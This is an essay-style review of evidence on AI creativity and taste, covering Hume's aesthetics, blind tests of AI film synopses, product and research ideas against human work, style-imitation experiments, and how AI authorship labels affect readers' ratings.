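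Sorkin's own evidence suggests a different objection, that the work has no person behind it. He recalled responding emotionally to an abstract painting at a party, but the feeling vanished when he learned that a machine had made it. He predicts that audiences will also care whether there is a person behind a work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) has the subtitle "When People Love AI-Generated Art, They Think a Human Made It". Believing that a human made the art may increase people's love for it, or people may assume that a human made anything they love. The worry may be smaller for film concepts, because actors and a director are behind the premise by the time an audience encounters it.

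### Could a model be one of Hume's critics?

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume asked how one person's taste can be better than another's if beauty exists only in the mind. He answered that some people are better equipped to judge, and that their joint verdict is the standard. He thought a true judge needs delicacy, practice, comparison, freedom from prejudice and good sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* warns against reading the essay apart from the rest of his philosophy, but the list works well as a set of tests.

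Hume explains delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a barrel of wine. One finds it good apart from a hint of leather, the other apart from a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather thong. Researchers could give a model a similar test by planting small flaws in good scripts. Passing it would show only part of what Hume meant, because a model could detect the flaws without being able to judge whether a script is good.

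Hume's requirements of practice and comparison seem easy to meet for a model whose training text includes more stories and criticism than anyone could read in a lifetime. But Hume also wanted the critic to read each important work more than once. He thought that a first reading is hurried and confused, and that some "florid and superficial" beauty pleases at first but soon grows dull.

That warning applies directly to post-training. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) describes training on the combined preferences of thousands of human raters as industrialising Hume's standard, and presumes that the raters are experts. Hume thought true judges were rare. If the raters are ordinary readers who look at two answers once and pick one, their verdict is the kind he distrusted, and a model trained on it would tend towards prose that impresses at first but becomes tiresome on rereading. *LLMs Generate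 Kitsch* (2026) makes a related accusation in its title. A simple test would be to ask the same readers to rate a story again a month later.

A model has no friends or rivals to prejudice its judgment, but it was trained on many reviews, so it may favour a script with Schrader's name on it. Swapping the names on two scripts would test this. Hume's idea of good sense includes seeing how the parts of a work fit together and serve its purpose, and a model that can find the plot hole in a 120-page script has some of it.

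A model might therefore pass every test that Hume's list suggests and still lack the feeling that, for him, constitutes a judgement of beauty. It would then reliably detect the standard without being one of the judges who set it, just as a thermometer can show that a bath is too hot without feeling any heat. Such a model may still be enough for a studio choosing between scripts.

Hume allowed for differences of taste in which nobody is at fault. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, and no standard can settle which is best. Averaging ratings is a poor way to handle such differences. Suppose half of an audience rates three film concepts 9, 3 and 7, and the other half rates them 3, 9 and 7. The third concept has the highest average but is nobody's favourite, so it sells no tickets if each person buys only one, for their favourite.

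### Predicting an audience and leading one

People use "taste" for at least three abilities. The first is predicting what an audience will like. The second is expert discernment, the ability to tell well-made work from badly made work, whether or not it is popular. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) uses this second sense, defining taste as telling good from bad by an explicit standard of craft, coherence and fitness for the brief, and warns that training on clicks and shares can confuse popularity with craft. The third is a personal point of view, meaning preferences that an artist holds before the audience shares them and that may eventually win the audience over.

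A machine could predict perfectly what people will like without having a point of view. Boden notes that Van Gogh sold only one painting in his lifetime. A program that accurately predicted what buyers wanted in the 1880s would have correctly forecast poor sales and recommended that he stop. A better program might forecast the taste of 1920 instead, but later taste depends partly on what people make and champion beforehand. Hume described each convert to a great poet as the cause of further conversions, a process that needs a first convert.

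Having a point of view also means defending it, as Sorkin defended the vodka. Post-training discourages this in an assistant by rewarding answers that people already prefer. If a user asks for beer instead, the assistant will usually comply. A user can tell the model to argue, but then the user has made the decision to resist.

AARON, a drawing and painting program that the artist Harold Cohen developed over decades, may be the nearest thing to a counterexample. Cohen called himself a first-class colourist and AARON a world-class one, and admitted that it used colour schemes he wouldn't have had the courage to try. Its colour choices were consistent and went beyond his own. Still, Cohen wrote the rules behind them, and he was the one who recognised that the colours were good.

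Nothing in this rules out a machine with a point of view, but a higher score at predicting audiences would not be evidence of one. The positions differ in what they lead one to expect:

| Position | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A short prompt supplies too few choices for good fiction | Blind readers prefer AI stories that users revised heavily to those from a single prompt | Blind readers rate single-prompt stories as highly as professionals' stories |
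| Models recombine and people do more | Blind coders find rule-changing concepts mainly among the human ones | They find them equally rarely in both sets |
| Judging well requires a life | Machine judges trail human experts most on the strangest work | Machine judges do as well on strange work as on familiar work |
| Audiences need a person behind the work | Ticket sales fall when audiences learn that AI supplied the idea | Audiences know and buy tickets anyway |
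| Training on ratings can capture Hume's standard | A model trained only on text from before 1970 picks the films of the 1970s that lasted | Its choices match the hits of the decade that people have since forgotten |
| A machine can have a point of view | A model keeps its preferences across users and prompts, and audiences come to share them | Its preferences change with the wording of the request |

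## Blind tests of AI concepts against human concepts

A blind test can check the claim that a machine cannot originate a good idea. For film, the most thorough test is a contest between GPT-4 and Patricio Pron, an Argentine novelist whom *Granta* magazine listed in 2010 among the 22 best young writers in Spanish. In *Pron vs Prompt*, Marco, Gonzalo and colleagues (2024) asked each contestant for 30 titles of imaginary films. Both then wrote a synopsis of about 600 words for each of the 60 titles. GPT-4 did this once in Spanish and once in English, so there were 60 synopses by Pron and 120 by GPT-4.

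Six literary experts, mostly teachers of literature, creative writing or translation, scored the synopses from 0 to 3 without knowing who had written which. Three read all the synopses in Spanish, and the other three read Pron's in Spanish and GPT-4's in English.

### A novelist against GPT-4

The experts rated Pron above GPT-4 on every measure. They gave him mostly 2s and 3s, and GPT-4 mostly 0s and 1s. For creativity he averaged 1.94, about twice GPT-4's score in either language. For originality of style he averaged 1.70, while GPT-4 averaged 0.63 in English and 0.36 in Spanish. GPT-4 received the top mark for creativity in 11 of 360 ratings, but no two experts gave it to the same synopsis.

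A 600-word synopsis is a piece of writing as well as an idea, so these scores could reflect GPT-4's prose more than its concepts. The experts rated theme separately from style, and Pron won there too, although good prose may improve a reader's opinion of the plot. One way to check is to throw the prose away. In Pron's highest-scoring synopsis, Walt Disney's quarrelling heirs thaw him out to run the company, and he builds a new empire by treating adults as children. In GPT-4's best English one, three siblings on the coast of Maine find an old key and try to learn why their mother disappeared. Pron's is still the one that a producer would remember the next morning. (GPT-4 was working from the title "Don't Tell Mom", but since the mother is missing, the siblings agree not to tell Dad.)

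GPT-4 wrote its best synopses in both languages from Pron's titles, while Pron wrote the Disney synopsis from one of GPT-4's, "Fragments of an invisible yesterday". GPT-4's other titles include "Echoes of a lost dream", "Echoes of the future" and "The echo of silenced voices", while Pron's include "Mental illness three days a week" and "Pick a card, any card. No, not that one! Another!" When GPT-4 worked from Pron's titles, its scores were 57% higher for originality of style and 45% higher for whether an expert would include the synopsis in an anthology. These percentages are large partly because the scores were so low, and the 57% increase is only about a fifth of a point. The paper concludes that these synopses were significantly more creative, but the improvement in the creativity rating itself could easily have been chance (p = 0.15).

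Pron did slightly better with GPT-4's titles than with his own. He told the researchers that he "did not like GPT-4 titles at all" and had tried to take them in a completely different direction. Being able to work against a dull title is useful for anyone getting ideas from AI, but GPT-4 showed little sign of this ability and wrote even duller synopses from dull titles. Marco and colleagues conclude that even supplying a title amounts to co-authorship. That seems to overstate the contribution of five words, but it fits Schrader's experience, where the words "a Paul Schrader film" strongly influenced the result.

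GPT-4 trailed Pron by more in Spanish than in English. The gap in ratings of whether the writer seemed to have a recognisable voice was 1.54 points in Spanish and 0.8 in English. The difference between languages was statistically reliable for style, creativity, voice and fitness for an anthology, but not for the attractiveness or originality of the theme. We would expect this pattern if GPT-4's ideas were much the same in both languages but its prose was worse in Spanish. Weaker prose therefore probably explains part of the gap that the Spanish-only experts saw.

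The blinding was imperfect. There were only two authors, and the experts got better at recognizing GPT-4 as they read. The bilingual experts also had an obvious clue, because every English text was GPT-4's. The three experts who read only Spanish didn't have that clue, yet they saw a larger gap than the bilingual experts did.

The researchers used a January 2024 version of GPT-4 and deliberately gave it one plain prompt with no revision. They also told the experts to imagine the synopsis of a non-existent film as a literary genre, which strongly favored Pron. His Disney film, for example, would be enjoyable to read about but very hard to clear legally. The result is strong evidence that a leading novelist beat GPT-4 at writing about imaginary films, and somewhat weaker evidence that he had better ideas for films that someone could make.

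### A small model against little-known films

Two of the same researchers got a very different result with a much weaker model. In *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing*, Marco, Rello and Gonzalo (2024) fine-tuned (further trained) BART-large, a small model from 2019, on about 42,000 film synopses. Given only a title, the model wrote a synopsis of around 80 tokens. The human-written synopses were of real films and came mainly from Wikipedia and film databases. In the blind version, 21 students on an international management course rated both kinds from 0 to 4.

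BART's synopses averaged 2.11 overall, compared with 1.85 for the human ones. The students found BART's synopses easier to read and understand. They were also more eager to see BART's films (1.44 against 1.22), though both scores were closer to "a little" than to "enough". The human synopses scored slightly higher on creativity (1.46 against 1.41), but the difference was well within chance.

The human synopses in this comparison came from Wikipedia, whose contributors describe a film's plot and have no reason to make it sound attractive. The researchers also chose films with fewer than 1,000 votes on IMDb so that the students would not recognise them, and the films' average rating was a mediocre 5.7 out of 10. Marco and colleagues regard the synopses as the work of average fiction writers, but the people who summarised the films were often not the people who invented them.

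The students may not have been reading very closely either. When a linguist examined BART's 60 synopses, nearly a third contradicted themselves. In one, a father dies in a car accident and later gets married. GPT-4o, tested only in this second analysis, never contradicted itself, but the linguist found a surprising association in only one of its synopses, compared with nine of BART's. Because BART contradicted itself so often, its surprising associations may not be a strength, and these counts are weak evidence of which model had the better ideas.

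In another version of the experiment, 20 different students knew which synopses were BART's. BART's overall lead shrank from 0.26 to 0.11, and its lead in how much students wanted to see the film disappeared. Yet Crosby and McKenzie (2025), in *The reel deal*, found no discernible bias against AI film pitches among 500 people. According to the researchers' account in Stuff (2025), each pitch gave a synopsis, a director and leading cast. Half of the participants learned that AI had produced the idea, and they expected to enjoy the films about as much as the other half did.

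The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Crosby and McKenzie's participants saw no human pitches. A third group of Marco's students, who believed that every synopsis came from a machine, were more eager to see the films than the students in the blind test. People may mark AI work down mainly when they see it alongside human work. This is mildly good news for a studio, since cinema audiences don't see the human pitch it rejected.

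### Premises from a 2026 model

Blind human ratings of concepts from models released in 2026 are scarce. *StorySpark* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides one small set. It uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash to search for story premises, building each one from a theme in five steps: background, characters, event, ending and twist. At each step the model proposes several options, scores them in context, rewrites or combines the better ones, and carries a selection forward. This crudely imitates the testing and discarding that Schrader says takes him months.

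Four people rated 20 premises from each source on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing where each came from. StorySpark's premises averaged 3.30. Titles of writing prompts that people posted on Reddit averaged 2.38, and game descriptions from Storium, a collaborative storytelling site, averaged 2.19.

| Source of premises | Fascination | Completeness | Originality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
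| StorySpark (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) | 2.70 | 4.08 | 3.12 | 3.30 |
| Reddit prompts | 2.81 | 2.04 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| Storium descriptions | 2.15 | 2.54 | 1.88 | 2.19 |

About three-quarters of StorySpark's lead over Reddit comes from completeness, which is an unfair measure for Reddit prompts because people post them for others to finish. Its lead in originality is more interesting, and goes against the usual complaint that AI is unoriginal. But the one-line prompts scored slightly higher on fascination, meaning the hook and the emotional pull, even though StorySpark generated, scored and revised its premises in five stages. With four raters and 20 premises, the difference of 0.11 is too small to mean anything. Still, it is disappointing that the extra stages didn't improve fascination, since a pitch depends on it.

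### Product ideas

Experiments with consumer products have larger samples and better controls. Terwiesch and colleagues compared GPT-4's ideas with those of MBA students, and GPT-4 produced 35 of the 40 ideas in the top tenth. An idea from GPT-4 was therefore seven times as likely as a student's to rank that high.

Human taste contributed to some of that. GPT-4 produced half of its ideas after being shown six examples that had scored well in earlier years of the course. Of the ideas produced with examples, 20% ranked in the top tenth, compared with 15% of those GPT-4 produced without examples and 2.5% of the students' ideas. Even without examples, GPT-4's ideas were six times as likely as the students' to rank in the top tenth.

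More persuasive writing doesn't explain GPT-4's lead of 6 to 9 percentage points. The test in which GPT-4 rewrote the students' ideas rules out a gain from its style of more than about 2.3 points. The ratings are also rough, since scores for the original and rewritten versions of an idea had a correlation of only 0.53, even though about 20 people had rated each idea. A studio that ranked pitches this way could trust the difference between two large groups of pitches far more than the difference between two individual pitches.

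The students' ideas did score higher on novelty. A separate panel rated how new each idea seemed compared with other products they had seen, from 0 to 100%. The students' ideas averaged 40.6%, while GPT-4's averaged 36.7% without examples and 36.1% with them. All three averages fall between "slightly" and "moderately" novel. Novelty had almost no relationship with purchase intent, so the slightly lower novelty of GPT-4's ideas did not hurt their commercial appeal. The difference in novelty would matter more to a film-maker who hopes to be remembered than to a maker of desk lamps.

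In a later experiment, models scored higher than people on originality, though the human competition was weaker. In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) asked 140 adults recruited online and seven language models to invent features for ten everyday products. Some started from an unmet need, while others had to borrow from a randomly chosen, unrelated thing, such as a cactus when designing a backpack. OpenAI's o3 then rewrote all 2,800 ideas as short descriptions in the same style, and about a thousand people rated them from 1 to 5.

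When starting from a need, people averaged 2.57 for originality, and all seven models scored reliably higher. The random prompts raised the human average to 2.93 but gave the models no overall benefit, perhaps because the models already ranged widely without them. Six of the seven models still scored reliably higher than people, led by o3 at 3.83. The exception was Llama-3.3-70b, which scored 3.02, not reliably different from the human average. Raters found the models' ideas more useful and more worth investing in, but found the human ideas more feasible.

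Some of the human ideas were much stranger than the average suggests. The most original tenth of the human ideas scored slightly higher for originality than the most original tenth of the models' ideas. One person proposed a phone with fans that create a cyclone to bring it back to its owner. Another, who had to take inspiration from a pickle, designed a green desk that smells of vinegar and releases juice when squeezed. Raters gave the desk 4.78 for originality and 1.22 for usefulness. People tended to copy how the source of inspiration looked or felt, whereas the models copied how it worked. For a car inspired by a pickle, people suggested bumpy green paint, and a model suggested capsules of brine that seal scratches.

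These people's ideas would probably fare better as film premises than they did as product designs. Low usefulness hurt the strangest ones, but a film premise doesn't need to be very useful. One person imagined a car that drives, climbs and floats on eight tentacles, which an animator could quickly draw even though nobody could sell it. A film premise does need to sustain a story, though, and a cyclone in a phone might be enough for only one scene.

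How well a model invents products may be a poor predictor of how well it invents stories. *AGC-Bench* (2026) ranks models on several kinds of creative task. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 lead overall, but the best model at problem solving, Kimi K2.5, is not among the top five in any other area.

### When somebody carries out the idea

All these raters judged ideas that nobody had tried. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid researchers to carry out the ideas being compared. In an earlier study, they had asked experts to rate research ideas about language models without knowing whether each came from a researcher or from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experts judged the AI's ideas to be more novel. For the new study, they randomly assigned one of these ideas to each of 43 researchers, who had three months to run the experiments and write a short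 paper. The researchers spent 103 hours on average. Another group of experts then reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
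| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost almost two points overall, while the human ideas lost 0.63. The AI ideas fell significantly further on all four measures, which eliminated their initial lead. The human ideas finished ahead on every measure, but with only 43 projects, those final differences could be due to chance.

Some of the fall came from changes the researchers made when they carried out the AI ideas. The AI often proposed studies with native speakers or other experts, which impressed the first reviewers, but for 6 of the 24 AI ideas the researchers used automatic scoring instead because it was cheaper. Leaving out those 6 ideas does not change the result. Researchers also spent about 19 hours more on the average human idea than on the average AI idea, which may have helped the human ideas a little. The larger cause seems to be that reviewers had more information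 after the ideas were executed. Before execution, they often wrote that an idea would be exciting if the experiments worked. Afterwards, they knew whether the experiments had worked, and they noticed missing comparisons and high costs that hardly anyone had raised before.

People are likely to judge a film pitch with the same generosity, because someone who likes a premise imagines a competent film of it, with the problems of the second act already solved. If language models are especially good at producing text that sounds like a promising idea, which is roughly what their training rewards, they should look best at the pitch stage. Si and colleagues also found that scores before execution were mostly only weakly correlated with scores afterwards. In terms of the selection formula, the experts' accuracy was low, and they also overrated the AI's ideas.

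Film differs from research, however, mostly in ways that suggest a smaller gap. An experiment can show that a proposed research method doesn't beat older ones, but no experiment can refute a premise about a thawed Walt Disney. Si and colleagues also forbade substantial changes to the method so that they would be testing the original idea. In film development, writers and producers change the ending, the setting and sometimes the premise itself, so a weak idea can improve along the way. But if they improve it enough, the AI may have contributed little to the finished film.

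Yang and colleagues ran a roughly similar test for film. They gave premises from different sources to the same AI story writer, and the stories based on StorySpark's premises ranked first. About 37% of them scored above 84 out of 100, roughly twice the share for the nearest competitor. This seems to be the opposite of the result for research ideas, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash invented StorySpark's premises, wrote the stories and did the main scoring. GPT-5.2, which had no part in the writing, also ranked StorySpark first. Still, an AI premise could suit an AI writer and leave a human screenwriter stuck partway through the script.

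The direction of the research result probably carries over to film, but its size does not. A sensible buyer would assume that an excellent-sounding AI pitch is weaker than it seems, and ask to see more before paying for it. Seeing more used to be expensive because somebody had to write the pages. Schrader got the first scene in minutes by asking for it, and it frightened him that the idea still seemed good once it was written out.

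### How the choice of opponent changes the verdict

These results conflict only if "human" means the same thing in each of them.

| Test | AI | Human side | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Seven models, including o3 | Adults recruited online | Adults recruited online | AI more original and useful, people more feasible |
| Marco and colleagues, small model | BART-large | Summaries of little-known films | Management students | AI ahead overall, level on creativity |
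| Terwiesch and colleagues | GPT-4 (2023) | MBA students | College-age consumers | AI ahead on purchase intent, slightly behind on novelty |
| Si and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Researchers | Researchers | AI ahead on paper, lead gone after execution |
| Marco and colleagues, contest with Pron | GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | A prize-winning novelist | Literary experts | Novelist far ahead |

In the table, AI seems to beat ordinary people, roughly match trained ones and lose to the best. *A Confederacy of Models* (2023), an older experiment with stories, is consistent with AI roughly matching trained people. Its human writers were writing students, and creativity was the only category in which they scored higher than all 12 models. Their lead in creativity over the best three models was small enough to be due to chance.

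These results are hard to interpret because the judges changed along with the human opponents. Ordinary people mostly judged ordinary work, while literary experts judged the novelist's. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) compared six earlier studies of AI and human writing and found much the same pattern. The exception was Porter and Machery's study, in which ordinary readers tended to prefer AI poems to poems by famous poets, including Shakespeare. A general audience might therefore have preferred the AI's work to Pron's too. The contest didn't use ordinary filmgoers as judges, and Marco and colleagues say they don't know whether an audience would have seen the same gap.

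Audiences disagree partly because they value different things. Marco and colleagues modelled the preferences of 101 readers and found two broad groups. One, mostly non-experts, gave more weight to readability and rich vocabulary, while the other, mostly experts, cared more about how themes develop and how feeling changes over the course of a story. A film concept has to please both kinds of reader, since a professional usually decides whether to make the film and the public decides whether to see it.

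Studies also disagree about whether the best ideas come from people or AI. TechRound reports a study in which the most creative tenth of participants beat every model tested, including versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, on tasks that included film plot summaries. But *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) reports that teams of models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, also beat humans when only the best ideas were compared. On six practical problems, the best AI idea scored 58% higher than the best human one, and the top 5% of AI ideas averaged 0.53, against 0.37 for the top 5% of human ideas.

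The two studies used different tasks, and the second tested newer models. TechRound's human winners were individuals whom the researchers had selected for their high scores, while the humans who lost in the second study worked in teams. Teams are not necessarily strong opponents, because the students whom Girotra and colleagues studied had better ideas when they first spent some time working alone. A studio deciding whether to replace its writers should care about the comparison with selected individuals, because its writers have also been selected.

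The screenwriting blog ScriptShadow judged a batch of AI loglines, the one- or two-sentence summaries that writers use to sell scripts, without comparing them to human ones. In *Will Taxi Driver 2 be written by AI?*, the test is whether a logline makes the reader want to see the film immediately. None of the AI loglines did, though none was bad. The blogger knew that AI had written them, and admits that human loglines rarely pass either. But this standard is closer to a buyer's than any average in the table, because a hundred loglines that are "not bad" can beat a hundred human ones on average without including one that a buyer would want to make.

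For a person with few ideas of their own, the relevant comparison is with what they would have come up with alone, not with the work of Pron or a studio's writers. Models from 2023 to 2025 already look strong in that comparison, at least for products, and there is no obvious reason why newer ones would look weaker.

The main evidence comparing AI with a leading writer is almost three years old, and updating it would be cheap. At the €25 an hour that Marco and colleagues paid their experts, having six experts read and score 120 synopses each would cost about €3,000, assuming ten minutes per synopsis. Pron would have to write new synopses, though, because the old ones are public and a current model may have been trained on them. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which compares AI research proposals with real papers from 2026, handles the same problem by testing four models from 2026, which may have been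 trained on some of the papers, and two that are too old to have been trained on any. A new film study could also include older models, but using new titles would be simpler, and Pron seems able to work even from bad titles.

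## How readers rate AI fiction, with and without knowing its author

Pron's contest with GPT-4 tested prose and ideas together. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) gave human writers and AI models the same scene to write, so any difference in quality had to come from the prose.

### Imitating fifty authors

The 28 human writers were aged 25 to 35, and almost all had or were working towards a master of fine arts (MFA) in creative writing at a leading American university. Five doctoral students of English helped the researchers choose 50 acclaimed authors for the writers to imitate, including Alice Munro, Stephen King and Han Kang. For each author, the researchers took a passage from a book and described its content. A writer got this description, some notes on the author's style and 20 sample excerpts, and wrote their own version of the scene in 200 to 450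 words. The pay was $75, and there was no time limit. Three writers imitated each author, which made 150 excerpts.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, and each wrote one excerpt per author. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors, making a separate version for each. They bought the ebooks, cut them into pieces of a few hundred words, had GPT-4o summarise each piece, and trained each version to turn the summaries back into the author's words. They left out the passage that the human writers had to recreate, although GPT-4o may have been trained on some of these famous books before the fine-tuning.

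Judges read a human and an AI version of the same scene, without knowing who wrote either, and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the original passage and chose the version closer to its style. The 28 writers were the expert judges but never judged their own work. The lay judges were 131 college-educated people from an online recruitment site. Three experts and five lay judges voted on each pair, and the majority decided.

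| Share of pairs that the AI text won | Quality, experts | Quality, lay judges | Style, experts | Style, lay judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | 17.3% | 56.0% | 28.0% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on the author's books | 62.2% | 68.9% | 81.1% | 80.0% |

When the models were only prompted, the experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of pairs. They chose GPT-4o's text in only 12% of its pairs, a rate that fine-tuning raised fivefold. Even before fine-tuning, the lay judges leaned towards AI on quality, though not on style. They preferred the AI text on quality in 56% of pairs, which could have been chance. However, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports the same experiment with 516 lay readers, who reliably preferred the prompted models' writing.

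Majority votes make these preferences look stronger than they are. When every judgement is counted separately, experts chose the fine-tuned model's text for quality 58% of the time, and lay readers 70%. The odds ratios in the 2025 paper exaggerate even more, because they divide the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human one, which counts each choice twice. Experts picked the prompted AI text a little over a quarter of the time, so they preferred the human text by less than three to one, but the paper describes this preference as "six- to eight-fold". The experts' reversal after fine-tuning is statistically reliable but modest, with a plausible range of 52% to 63%, and it depends on only 30 AI excerpts, each compared with three human ones.

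In one pair that the judges compared, a human writer and a fine-tuned model each retold a passage by Marilynne Robinson in which the narrator misses a woman called Sylvie. The human wrote, "Sylvie disappeared for a while, like a mouse, but then she came back." The model wrote that "her absence was a thing so full of longing it became a presence". An expert praised the rhythm of the model's full sentence, and a lay judge called the AI version very poetic. The mouse is the fresher image, but it doesn't fit Robinson's style.

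### What has changed since 2024

In an earlier test, published in 2024, Chakrabarty and other colleagues compared 12 stories from *The New Yorker* with 36 that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 wrote from one-sentence summaries of the same plots. Creative-writing professors, literary agents and MFA-trained authors judged each story by answering 14 yes-or-no questions based on a standard test of creative thinking. When Marco and colleagues converted the answers into preferences, the experts favoured the AI story in only about 2% of comparisons.

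The first step in the rise from 2% to 17% to 62% is hard to interpret as progress. The models were newer, but the human writers were mostly students instead of published *New Yorker* authors. The texts were much shorter, and neither side had to build a plot. The second step is more informative, because the same experts judged work from the same model before and after fine-tuning. It suggests that a good part of GPT-4o's weakness came from how it had learned to write, and that a few hours of further training could correct it.

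All the models in the later experiment are more than two years old, so the 82.7% is a poor guide to what prompting can achieve now. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite newer evidence from ordinary readers, a *New York Times* quiz of March 2026 in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI ones. People who take a quiz about AI writing are not a random sample, but the result is close to the 57% that the 516 lay readers gave to prompted models.

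### How far the result extends

In this experiment, the famous author had already come up with the ideas and chosen among them. Robinson decided there should be a narrator, a berry and a statue of a woman in the woods, and GPT-4o wrote from a summary of those decisions in a style it had learned from her books. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about how well AI can write from an author's ideas in her style, but no evidence about how well it can come up with ideas. Schrader's AI had a harder task because it had to invent the scene with the BMW as well as write it.

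The human writers were also at a disadvantage. They were imitating someone else's voice, and as Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge, people with MFAs may not be especially good mimics. They had 20 excerpts to learn from, while fine-tuning used on average 583 times as much text as the prompt contained. Nobody compared the AI's writing with the actual author's, because judges might have recognised the original or found it online. A 450-word excerpt also can't show whether a writer can sustain a story for 300 pages. The researchers thought models of the time could not do that without human help.

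Still, many commercial writing jobs, such as staff writing on a long-running television series, consist of turning somebody else's outline into prose in an established style. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on an author and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. The human writers would have charged $25,000 for the same length at the experiment's rates, though a person would still have to steer and edit the model's raw text into a book. The amount of text available from an author made little difference to the results, so imitating a writer with only a few novels would work nearly as well.

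### Why experts and lay readers disagree

Each judge had to explain the choice in a few sentences. Lay judges often wrote that the better text flowed well or was easier to follow. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for writing long sentences. Experts wrote and quoted more, and tended to discuss the narrator's point of view and the choice of details. Two of them independently marked down the same imitation of Annie Ernaux for explaining the narrator's discomfort among rich people. They preferred the version in which she watches a girl eating yogurt and admits that she didn't know what yogurt was.

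The experts also agreed with one another far more than the lay readers did. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, the experts scored 0.41 on the quality of the prompted texts, compared with 0.08 for the 516 lay readers. The 57% lay preference is therefore small and comes from readers who agreed very little with one another, so it doesn't show a settled public taste.

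Marco and colleagues formed their two groups of readers, one mostly lay and the other mostly expert, without using information about the readers' backgrounds. They described 1,471 stories from five earlier studies by 17 features that software can compute, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and how predictable the text is to a language model. For each reader, they trained a program to predict which of two stories that reader would prefer, then grouped the readers by the features that each program relied on.

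The stories that experts favoured were less cheerful and had wider swings of feeling, and their neighbouring sentences were less closely connected. A reader who wants prose to flow could see those looser connections as a fault. Smooth transitions and a warm tone may therefore raise an AI story's ratings among non-experts but lower them among experts. Across the studies, business students preferred the AI text in 58% of comparisons and literature students in 23%, while the experts who read Pron and GPT-4 preferred it in 13%.

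One weakness in this explanation is that the experts and lay readers read different stories by different models, so some of the apparent difference in taste could come from the stories. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment, both groups read the same pairs, and the experts still preferred the human text almost twice as often as the lay readers did (82.7% against 44%), so the two groups do disagree, at least about prompted AI.

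But after fine-tuning, the gap between experts and lay readers shrank from 39 percentage points to 7. This suggests that the experts had been objecting to specific habits of AI prose, rather than wanting the opposite of what lay readers wanted. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted texts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among prompted texts, the experts were less likely to choose those that Pangram flagged most confidently, and the density of clichés explained about 16% of that relationship. Lay readers did not mind these texts. Fine-tuning removed the habits, and with them much of the experts' reason to disagree, though in the larger sample lay readers still favoured AI by a wider margin.

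This finding also casts some doubt on whether the experts were truly blind to authorship. An expert who has marked many student essays knows what ChatGPT sounds like, and may have disliked a text partly because it sounded like ChatGPT. Some of the 82.7% may therefore reflect a judgement about the author, which blinding was supposed to prevent.

### The writers learn what they chose

A few weeks later, 21 of the 28 writers were interviewed for an hour each about the results. Each had received 15 pairs of excerpts to look through beforehand. In ten, a judge had preferred an AI text to the writer's own, and in the other five, the writer had preferred an AI text to somebody else's. One writer was "pretty horrified". Another described the AI as a competent writer who is "sometimes kind of funny and understands irony". A third was more disappointed by their own votes for AI than by other judges'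 votes for it, because "you want to always be picking the person".

Several writers lost confidence in their taste. One admitted looking mainly for readability and worried about choosing the easier text over the more unusual one. Experts make a similar complaint about lay readers. Another went back to their own work to look for something a machine couldn't mimic. A writer who teaches planned to run all the students' work through AI checkers, though Pangram, one such checker, would have missed nearly all of the texts from fine-tuned models that had caused the alarm.

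The interviews are a good record of how it feels to lose to an AI, but they probably overstate how badly the writers' judgement had failed, because the researchers sent out only pairs that the AI had won. A representative sample of the prompted texts would have shown the writers that experts, including themselves, chose the human version most of the time.

Many of the writers responded that the value of writing lies in the process, in the intention behind the work, or in the reader's contact with another person. One argued that people buy a book expecting "another mind at work on the other side". Another doubted that anybody wants a novel whose cover names AI as the author. These claims are partly predictions about readers, which researchers can test by changing the name on the cover.

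### The same words under a different name

In a pure labelling experiment, everyone reads the same text and only the stated author varies. An early study came close. According to the University of Florida's *AI- or Human-Written Scripts?* (2023), researchers took a 1,000-word story by ChatGPT, made a second version with added metaphors and imagery, and varied the stated author of each. Readers enjoyed the two versions equally but enjoyed a story more when they thought a person had written it.

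The largest body of evidence is *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, for which Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. In most of them, people read a short text by ChatGPT. Half were told that an AI had written it, and half that the author was a poet or a participant in an earlier study. On average, the AI label lowered ratings by 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*.

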